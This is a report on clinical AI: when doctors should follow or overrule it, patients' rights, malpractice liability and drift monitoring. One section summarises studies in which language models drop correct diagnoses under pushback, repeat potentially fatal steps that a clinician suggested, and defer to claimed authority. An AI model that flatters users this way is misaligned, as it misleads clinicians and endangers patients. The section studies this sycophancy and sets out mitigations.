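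The EU's AI Act and guidelines from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for a human to be able to reject an AI's output. Under this approach, Dr. Parker would discard the recommendation and monitor the patient. Pozzi and colleagues object that these documents do not specify when overruling is right, and that a doctor who simply discards the output loses whatever was useful in it. As an example of the harm overruling can do, they cite a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff had overridden a computerized safety system, and they acknowledge that medical examples are scarce. The Kenyan trial is better evidence, since clinical officers there ignored at least 16% of the red alerts that were sound. Still, the AI Act requires only that a human be able to overrule the system, and does not advise doing so whenever the two disagree.

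Kempt and Nagel propose requiring a second opinion from another physician when an AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a program cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and that the second doctor might favour yet another treatment. The objection about delay seems overstated, because calling another doctor takes minutes.

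A bigger weakness is that the rule never applies when the doctor and the system agree. Pozzi and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues. If the doctor shares half of the system's mistakes, those mistakes go unchecked, as they would if a second model with the same overlap were checking the first.

Pozzi and colleagues propose finding the source of a disagreement before trying to resolve it. The doctor and the system may have different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently, or the recommendation may reflect different values. Dr. Parker could look for missing evidence, reconsider how serious the bleeding risk is, or ask what the patient most wants to avoid. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of PE-TER's output without following it. Pozzi and colleagues advise against a standard protocol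 for every disagreement, because both sides may be partly right, or both wrong.

Their proposal is the most useful of the four because it tells the doctor what to do next. It is compatible with a list of checks, because the list sets the questions without deciding the answer. A compromise such as a short course still carries a risk of bleeding and may protect less well against another clot, so Dr. Parker would need a medical reason to choose it. The proposal gives little guidance when the doctor and the system disagree despite having the same evidence. Their track records are then the best guide, and the case for deference is strongest.

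In the pneumonia example, deferring to the flag would mean giving antibiotics to a young man who probably doesn't need them, and overruling it would mean dismissing a 16% chance that he does. It is better to treat the flag as one piece of evidence and look for more before deciding.

### Arguing with a language model

An AI image reader gives the same output however much the doctor objects, but an LLM can change its answer in reply. If it adopts her view, the reply may read like a colleague's reconsidered opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much clinicians' views change these models' answers. They used 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since January 2024, and tested 21 configurations of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Some configurations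 differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The researchers ran each case 20 times per condition because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

In one experiment, the model received either the case alone or the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% without the clinician's input to 93.5% with it.

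When the clinician was right, expert input made the models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of that gain must be copying, since the answer was on the expert's list. For the misleading version, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with mistakes an inexperienced clinician might make. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

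Clinicians had judged some of the mistaken steps capable of causing death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one run, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%.

In the second experiment, Lopez and colleagues took runs in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to choose one diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second, which gives the likelihood ratio of the model's agreement.

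| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

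Suppose a doctor and an LLM disagree, one of them is right, and the doctor thinks both are equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to her diagnosis, her chance of being right rises from 50% to about 51%, because the model would almost certainly have switched whether she was right or wrong. If GPT-5 with reasoning switched, her chance would rise to about 80%. But it would seldom switch, since it kept its wrong answer almost three times out of four when the clinician was right. If it kept its answer, her chance would fall only to about 44%.

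A doctor would need to know both rates for the exact model and settings she uses to judge how strongly the model's agreement supports her view. She almost never has them, and without them, the model's agreement after a challenge is weak evidence that she is right.

Clinicians cannot keep models from accepting wrong diagnoses by arguing well, either. Almost all configurations accepted plausible wrong diagnoses more often than implausible ones, but GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of suggestions that would not appear on any expert's list. When the clinician gave reasons for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning switched in 45.7% of runs, compared with 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching in 42.9% of runs when given reasons and 73.9% when given none.

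The experiment used simulated clinicians whose arguments were short and polished, so the percentages may differ in real conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since then.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

A doctor may prefer to challenge a recommendation without revealing her own view. Samsel and colleagues tested this kind of challenge in *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (2026). According to Di Palma and colleagues, Samsel's team gave ten LLMs written cases and then asked "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information. Overall accuracy fell because the models abandoned correct diagnoses more often than they corrected wrong ones.

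The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, the question changed 4% to 8% of the answers to 376 exam questions and barely affected accuracy. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, o1-preview changed 12 of its 40 answers and its accuracy fell from 90% to 78%, while the other models changed none. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), which studied LLMs in general, one model's correct answers fell from 133 to 67, while another's rose from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten wrong answers and changed nine correct answers to wrong ones.

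The problem persists in newer models. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both free to ordinary users. A simulated patient described the illness, received a diagnosis, and then pushed back three times without adding any symptoms. When the patient expressed doubt without suggesting an alternative, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average.

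High confidence did not reliably prevent models from abandoning a diagnosis. After neutral follow-up questions, seven of the nine models abandoned at most 11.4% of the diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence. After disagreement with no reason given, the share ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, to 93.5% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

When the patient insisted on a similar but incorrect diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. They often switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. Each model's accuracy on exam-style cases fell by about 12 points. Manoranjan and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning modes. Results from Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasoning would have made at least some of the models less likely to change their diagnoses, though this would also make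 them harder to correct.

AI models are less accurate when a wrong suggestion is attributed to a doctor. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases, then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when the diagnosis was attributed to clinicians. In a stricter test with GPT-5-mini, in which only the description of the source changed, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found a similar pattern with dental images. Gemini's accuracy was 65.0% with a neutral prompt, 53.0% with a misleading suggestion and 32.5% with an authoritative one.

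Medical training may not make a model keep a correct diagnosis when a doctor disputes it. In Manoranjan's study, MedGemma-27B resisted patients better than its general-purpose base model. In *ROUNDS*, it went from a correct to a wrong diagnosis in only 1.2% of cases after advice from neighbours, but in 30.9% after advice from clinicians. It seems to have been much more resistant to lay people than to doctors, who are the intended users of most diagnostic software.

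Reporting colleagues' opinions to the model has a similar effect. When Fang and colleagues described a panel of five clinicians in the prompt, accuracy rose with the number who supported the correct diagnosis, although the clinical findings stayed the same. If a doctor types that two consultants suspect lymphoma and the model then ranks lymphoma first, the ranking probably just repeats their opinion.

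### Asking the model before stating a view

For models that easily change their answers when challenged, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's own list of diagnoses before entering the clinician's reasoning. Models that rarely change their answers are better used for a separate second opinion than for discussion. The trial by Everett and colleagues supports this advice, since the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses far more often when the clinician had answered first.

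The doctor can still list her own likely diagnoses beforehand, as long as she writes them where the model cannot read them. She then enters only the findings and compares the two lists. If they differ, she asks which finding would distinguish between the leading diagnoses and looks for it. It is sensible to enter the new result in a fresh conversation, without the earlier argument, so that any change in the answer is more likely to come from the finding than from her objection.

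Sometimes the model has to read the clinician's reasoning, for example because it is already in the notes. Lopez and colleagues found that it helps to precede the reasoning with a statement that the clinician is not confident in it. Misleading input lowered the share of runs in which GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement reversed this drop without reducing the benefit of good input. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps, and the researchers did not test it against arguments.

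Software designers can also run the case many times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half the answers. Across all 21 configurations, the models repeated an average of 32.1% of potentially fatal suggestions without this filter and 5.3% with it. The filter kept about 73% of the helpful steps, so the doctor would still have to check what was missing.

### Recording the reason

Di Palma and colleagues want the clinician to document why she accepted, modified, rejected or escalated an output that matters to the decision. "Disagree with AI, clinical judgment" meets that requirement in form only, because nobody can check it. A useful note for the young man could read:

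> Software version 3.2 flagged suspected pneumonia on the 14:10 chest X-ray. Before seeing the result, I had estimated the probability at 2% because the patient had no fever and a clear chest. The mark in the right lower lung is unchanged since last year's film, and a radiologist who was not told of the flag read it as an old scar. I am not prescribing antibiotics. Follow-up is by phone in 48 hours, or in person sooner if the patient becomes feverish or breathless.

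The doctor's note disputing the recommendation contains the AI's output, the evidence that outweighed it, and a plan in case the doctor is wrong. If the patient returns with a fever, the next doctor can see at once which part of the reasoning no longer holds. The doctor also has to record the estimate before the outcome is known, because people can easily remember being more certain than they were.

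Doctors should record their reasons for following important recommendations as well as for overruling them. If they explain only the overrulings, following the system takes less paperwork, and the hospital cannot tell whether a doctor checked a recommendation before accepting it. The record's first use is to let a colleague reopen the decision while there is still time to change it, though it may also matter later to a patient or a court.

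## Answering a patient, a complaint or a court

A patient who doubts an AI-assisted diagnosis starts with much less information than the doctor. She has not seen the image or the software's output, and she may not know that software was used.

### What a patient may ask

The philosophers Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a bare right to say "I disagree" is empty. To contest a diagnosis effectively, they say, a patient needs information about four things: the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the clinicians divided the work. They split these into 13 items. For the young man whose chest X-ray the invented pneumonia system flagged, the questions and answers might be:

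| Subject | What he may ask | What the hospital could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What data about me did it use, and where did they come from? | One chest X-ray, taken today on the emergency department's fixed machine |
| Bias | What did it learn from, who labelled those data, and what biases did anyone test for? | Films from four hospitals, labelled by radiologists. The maker compared men with women and young with old, but not ethnic groups |
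| Performance | How accurate is it, and how do you know? What was the result based on, what else could it be, and what would make you reconsider? | 90% sensitivity and specificity in a test on our own patients. It highlighted the lower right lung. The mark could be an old scar, and last year's film would help to settle that |
| Division of labour | What did the AI do, what did people do, and who is responsible? | The AI flagged the film. The emergency doctor makes the diagnosis and answers for it, and a radiologist reads the film within 24 hours |

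Most patients will never ask for this information, so Ploug and Holm want hospitals to be able to supply all 13 items on request, but to volunteer every time only that an AI gave advice and the clinician used it. They concede that collecting the information and training staff to explain it will cost money, but argue that the requirement will not make systems less accurate, because a patient can contest a diagnosis without a step-by-step account of the calculation.

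That is true of most of the list, but not of the item about which inputs produced the result, because heat maps and written reasoning can be wrong about those inputs. Hospitals may also lack the answers, because few public summaries of AI devices describe the patients studied.

It is less clear that patients can use the information. A man who hears "90% sensitivity" is likely to think he has a 90% chance of pneumonia, when his chance after the AI flags him is about 16%. Ploug and Holm say hospitals have a duty to help patients work out whether they have good grounds to object, and a doctor who tells him the 16% figure has mostly met that duty.

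### Explanations that miss the question

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current explanation methods often produce answers to questions the patient did not ask. They compare this to a patient who asks why her ultrasound scan needed a contrast agent. A doctor could correctly reply that the agent reflects sound waves and makes blood flow visible, but the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctor suspects cancer.

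Patients ask about AI advice for different reasons too. A woman deciding whether to have surgery wants to know how certain the diagnosis is, so she needs to hear how accurate the system is and why the doctor relies on it. A patient surprised that her neighbour had the same symptoms but a different diagnosis needs to hear why she has this disease and not the other one, and few classifiers can generate that explanation. A patient who suspects a mistake wants somebody to look again, and a list of weighted inputs won't satisfy him.

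The paper makes one technical error in describing most explanation methods as accounts of how a system works in general. LIME, its main example, explains single outputs, and so do heat maps. The argument still holds, because even a perfectly faithful heat map of this patient's lung would not show why the doctor trusted the system's output.

### A second opinion, or no AI at all

In other articles, Ploug and Holm argue for two further rights, including a right to a second opinion on an AI-supported diagnosis. They think this opinion could come from another, independent AI system. Two systems may share mistakes, so a radiologist who has not seen the first output is a safer choice.

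The other right is to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. The grounds given for it include bias and opacity, the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values, and reasonable worries about how AI will affect health care and society. A patient who refuses because of worries about health care and society would not have to show that the system is inaccurate.

Refusing AI can burden other people. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings than the usual two per mammogram, so each woman who refused it would add almost one reading to radiologists' workload. If 5% of 100,000 women refused, radiologists would have about 4,400 more readings to do. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2021) accept that a right to contest must be proportionate to the burden it places on others, and the same condition seems reasonable for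 refusal.

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, describes where such rights fail in practice. Patients cannot meaningfully refuse AI if the hospital has no reasonable alternative without it. In an emergency, discussing the options may delay treatment. Unconscious or delirious patients cannot choose for themselves, and teenagers and their parents may disagree. Patients with poor digital skills, who have the most to gain from these rights, are the least able to use them. Yu wants stronger safeguards where the AI has more authority and an error would do more harm, and research to test whether the safeguards work.

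### What European law gives patients

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest EU law comes to a right of refusal. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but a patient who has consented can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

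A diagnosis that a doctor signs may still count as based "solely" on automated processing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) explains that European data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful, which means the person must be competent to judge the output and have the power to change it. An emergency doctor who examines the patient and looks at the film again probably meets that test, but a doctor who clicks "accept" on a hundred results an hour may not.

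In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision, even though a bank makes the final choice. Its reason was that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. By analogy, an AI's diagnosis could count as the decision if clinicians almost always follow it. That would be hard to argue for a system like the one in the Kenyan trial, where staff often ignored the red alerts, but much easier for IDx-DR, which gives a result without a clinician interpreting the photograph. Van Kolfschooten considers the question unresolved for medicine and expects the answer to depend on the individual case.

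If Article 22 applies, the patient can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what that means on 27 February 2025, in a case where an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court required the company that ran the check to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of their data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

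A hospital could easily meet parts of this requirement. It can rerun an infection score with a normal temperature and tell the patient how the result changes. An X-ray allows no such simple variation, and a heat map that does not reflect what the network used would not describe the procedure "actually applied". Oddly, the ruling also means that a patient loses this right to an explanation when the doctor makes a genuine decision of her own, and has to rely on the ordinary duty of doctors to inform their patients.

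The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover most diagnostic devices. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, entitles people to a clear account of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices fall outside it because they are not on that list. They become high-risk by another route, as guidance from the MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, explains. The article never mentions medical devices, although Van Kolfschooten writes that it explicitly excludes them.

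The distinction matters because some health software is on the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* names systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, and systems for emergency patient triage. In one of the European Commission's examples, software that invites women to a mammogram and checks their eligibility is high-risk, but software that only identifies people who need preventive care generally is not. Patients could therefore have a right to an explanation when a program ranks them in an emergency waiting room, but would not have one when a program reads their X-rays. In its draft guidelines, the Commission says only that triage systems "may qualify", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

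### Disclosure rules in US states

Some US states require healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI. Texas's SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day the treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Under California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, a message about a patient's health written by generative AI must carry a notice saying so and tell the patient how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

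The Texas rules match the only duty that Ploug and Holm apply to every diagnosis made with AI advice. None of the three laws gives the patient a right to an explanation of the result or to a diagnosis made without AI.

### A missed pneumonia becomes a claim

Suppose a 72-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a fever and breathlessness. The invented system's output for her chest X-ray is "pneumonia not suspected", and the doctor sends her home without antibiotics. A radiologist should read the X-ray within 24 hours, but the department is short of staff and does not read it for three days. By then she is in intensive care, and she has lasting lung damage afterwards.

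The patient can first complain to the hospital. A useful reply would state what the system displayed and who looked at it, and include a fresh reading of the film by a radiologist who knows neither the system's output nor the patient's outcome. Agyei's framework for clinical AI also includes incident investigation and a route to redress, but as proposals, not existing legal duties.

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the United States and Germany share this framework. The main difference is who judges the breach. American jurors choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an expert the court appoints.

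**The doctor.** The test for negligence is roughly whether the doctor did what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. Following wrong advice from the system therefore does not by itself prove negligence or excuse it. This doctor could argue that the negative result had lowered the probability of pneumonia from 30% to 5%. The patient's lawyers would answer that 5% is too high to send a frail, breathless woman home, and that the doctor could see the film herself. If a technician had taken the film with a portable machine, which is outside the system's intended use, the doctor's reliance on the result would be much harder to defend.

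If the system had flagged this patient's film, the flag would have meant a probability of about 79%, and the doctor would have needed a strong reason to overrule it. For the young man, a flag meant a probability of 16%, so an unchanged mark on last year's film would probably be enough. A doctor who dismissed either flag without looking at the film again would have skipped a step that the system's intended use requires. Her best evidence for overruling a flag is a note of her reasons, written before anyone knew the outcome.

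A patient who proves a clear breach may still lose on causation. Suppose prompt antibiotics would have cut the risk of lasting lung damage from 30% to 20%. Of every 30 patients harmed after a delay, 20 would have been harmed anyway, so there is a one in three chance that the delay caused this woman's injury. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject her claim, although some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

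**The hospital.** Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ, and in many places for their own organizational failures. The three-day wait for a radiologist may be the strongest part of this woman's case, and it has little to do with AI. Her lawyers could also ask whether the hospital had validated the system locally, trained its staff and chosen a sensible cut-off. Courts have barely tested whether a hospital is negligent if it skips local validation. Responsibilities inside hospitals are often unclear too. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, mentions a study in which it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed blood clots in the lung.

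**The maker.** One missed pneumonia does not prove that the software is defective. A system with 90% sensitivity misses one sick patient in ten, and this maker disclosed that. The woman would need further evidence, for example that an update had lowered the sensitivity to 75%, or that the maker knew of a weakness and did not warn users. In the United States, the maker usually has a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. Clearance through the 510(k) pathway generally does not block such lawsuits. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* noted in 2020 that courts in Britain and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

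The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against makers easier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Several provisions help her to do so:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
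- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.
- The maker stays liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

A system that the hospital bought in 2025 remains under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. No court has yet decided how much safety a patient may expect from a system with a disclosed miss rate of one in ten. The Directive leaves the negligence of doctors and hospitals to national law. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI.

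### The records each side would want

| Side | Records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The output as displayed, with the time, software version and cut-off. The log of who opened the film and when. The radiology queue for those three days | To establish what staff knew and how long they waited |
| Doctor | Her note, especially any estimate made before she saw the output. Her training record. The error rates the hospital had given her | To prove that she decided carefully with the information she had |
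| Hospital | The local validation, the maker's instructions, the contract, and earlier complaints with its response to them | To prove that it chose and ran the system carefully, or that the maker misinformed it |
| Maker | The original image file, the hospital's settings, the validation studies and the update history | To prove that the software met its specification, or that the hospital used it outside its intended use |

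Some of these records will be lost unless somebody decides in advance to keep them. If the maker has replaced version 3.2, nobody can run the film through that version again without an archived copy. An LLM's answers vary, so the hospital also has to save what the doctor typed and the reply she received.

The records can also hurt the side that keeps them. A log showing that the doctor had the film open for four seconds would be very damaging.

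### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Researchers have tested how juries might react by giving members of the public an invented lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. A radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or a lung abnormality, and the participants decided whether the radiologist was liable. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient was:

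| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, in the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Disagreement between the AI and the radiologist harmed the defence much more than agreement helped it.

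Hindsight probably contributes to this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist could have missed it without being at fault. If AI software flagged the abnormality, it had already pointed it out at the time of the original reading.

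Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. The useful figure for a doctor who dismissed a flag is the share of flags that are wrong. For the invented system, that share is 50% when 10% of patients have the disease and 84% when 2% do, so the defence would need the share at the doctor's own hospital, which local validation provides.

It also matters whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a later experiment in which 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did, a difference of 22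 points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). The 53% is close to the 56% in the first experiment for a radiologist who had no AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for missing something the AI flagged. The extra reading takes time, and the clinical evidence for recording one's own view first is weaker than this legal evidence.

Researchers at Brown and Penn State worry that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird says that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

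These experiments do not show that AI makes a radiologist more likely to lose a lawsuit overall, because every participant read about a doctor who had already made a mistake. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10 of 100 brain bleeds. The AI flags 9 of those 10, and she changes her mind about 6 of them. She now misses 4, including 3 that the AI flagged. If every patient whose bleed she missed sued, and jurors decided as they did in the first experiment, she would lose an average of 5.6 cases without AI and 2.7 with it.

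### Following or rejecting advice about treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes another experiment, with 2,000 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. In different versions, the AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new samples, including 248 German doctors, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint.

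| Participants | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted high dose | Rejected high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose, but that doctor had departed from ordinary practice as well as from the AI's advice. The first and last columns give a cleaner comparison, because the patient received the standard dose in both and only the AI's advice differed. In that comparison, US adults rated the doctor who disagreed with the AI 1.2 points lower in 2020 and 0.4 points lower in 2023. The difference was 0.3 points among German adults and 0.2 among German doctors,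 and the last was not statistically significant.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Their results suggest that German experts would judge a doctor who rejects AI advice and gives standard care less harshly than an American jury would. However, they tested treatment choices, and a missed diagnosis may provoke a harsher reaction. No participant in any of these studies sat through a trial with opposing experts and deliberated with other jurors.

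### Cases up to late 2026

Experts told Bettelheim that few precedents address how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and off the public record, so precedents may take years to appear.

The best-known pending cases concern other uses of software in health care. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes two lawsuits over TruDi, a system from the company Acclarent that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Two patients suffered a carotid artery injury and a stroke after operations in 2022 and 2023. One of them alleges that the system gave the surgeon wrong information about where the instruments were. Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute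 over blacked-out passages in its documents.

In the other case, patients' families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for care that patients still needed. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over some of the documents the families requested, including material on how it used the algorithm. Neither court has decided who was at fault, but the rulings suggest that a company's internal records about its software can become evidence. A patient with a missed diagnosis would need such records too.

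Doctors' organizations want lawmakers to settle who is liable for AI errors rather than wait for the courts. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, warned in June that current law could make them fully liable for an AI's mistakes, according to the news site Arab48. The society wants the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers share the liability. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, is preparing guidance.

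Both organizations have a good case that developers should be liable for defects no doctor could have noticed. A general liability shield for clinicians is riskier because it would weaken their incentive to check an output before acting on it. If the software turned out not to be defective, an injured patient might also have nobody left to sue. Limiting the shield to doctors who used the system as intended and recorded why they accepted or rejected its advice would avoid much of this risk.

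## Checking that the system still works after deployment

The accuracy figures a doctor relies on, or a hospital cites in court, come from a test that ended months or years earlier. The patients, equipment, software or staff may have changed since then. Researchers call the resulting mismatch drift.

### How the evidence goes out of date

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patients and earlier steps of care as causes. It adds that models built before COVID-19 behaved unpredictably during the pandemic. Even better equipment can cause problems, because new technology may measure something more accurately than the equipment used to collect the training data (Rotalinti et al., 2026).

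In covariate drift, the inputs change, for example because the hospital buys an X-ray machine that produces sharper images. In concept drift, the same input comes to indicate a different diagnosis, as when a hazy chest X-ray became much more likely to mean a viral infection in 2020. A hospital can detect covariate drift from the inputs alone, but it needs confirmed diagnoses to detect concept drift.

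Clinicians also change their behavior in response to the system. If emergency doctors come to trust the hypothetical pneumonia system, they may start ordering X-rays for patients with milder coughs. Pneumonia then becomes rarer among the patients X-rayed, and a larger share of the system's flags are wrong.

Some variation in performance is normal after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a COVID-19 system whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 depending on the period.

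### Why a useful warning can look worse

Checking a system that predicts future illness poses an additional problem, because doctors may prevent the illness it predicted. Suppose an alarm with 90% sensitivity and specificity monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent sepsis in half of the 90 patients it correctly flags.

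| | Nobody acts on the alarm | Doctors act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 55 |
| Of these, flagged beforehand | 90 | 45 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 82% |
| Share of flags followed by sepsis | 50% | 25% |

The alarm works as well as before and has prevented sepsis in 45 people, but its performance figures have fallen. IntuitionLabs advises hospitals to check for this possibility before concluding that a system has deteriorated. Retraining the alarm on the new data could do harm, because the next version would learn that such patients often turn out fine. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death had learned the same kind of misleading pattern.

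If an alarm prompts treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, a correct alarm can look like a false one. A hospital can check how many flagged patients received treatment before the outcome. A cleaner test would withhold the alarm for a small random group of patients, but this is hard to justify if the hospital already has good evidence that the alarm helps. The system that detects pneumonia on X-rays largely avoids the problem, because later treatment doesn't change an X-ray that has already been taken.

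### What to watch without a diagnosis

Monitoring starts with a log. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation if the output materially affected care. The hospital should also log the cut-off and the X-ray machine so it can compare results before and after a change.

A hospital can track several useful quantities without knowing the true diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists missing values and override rates, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists alert rates. For an AI that reads images, the hospital can also track the share of unusable images and the distribution of scores on each machine.

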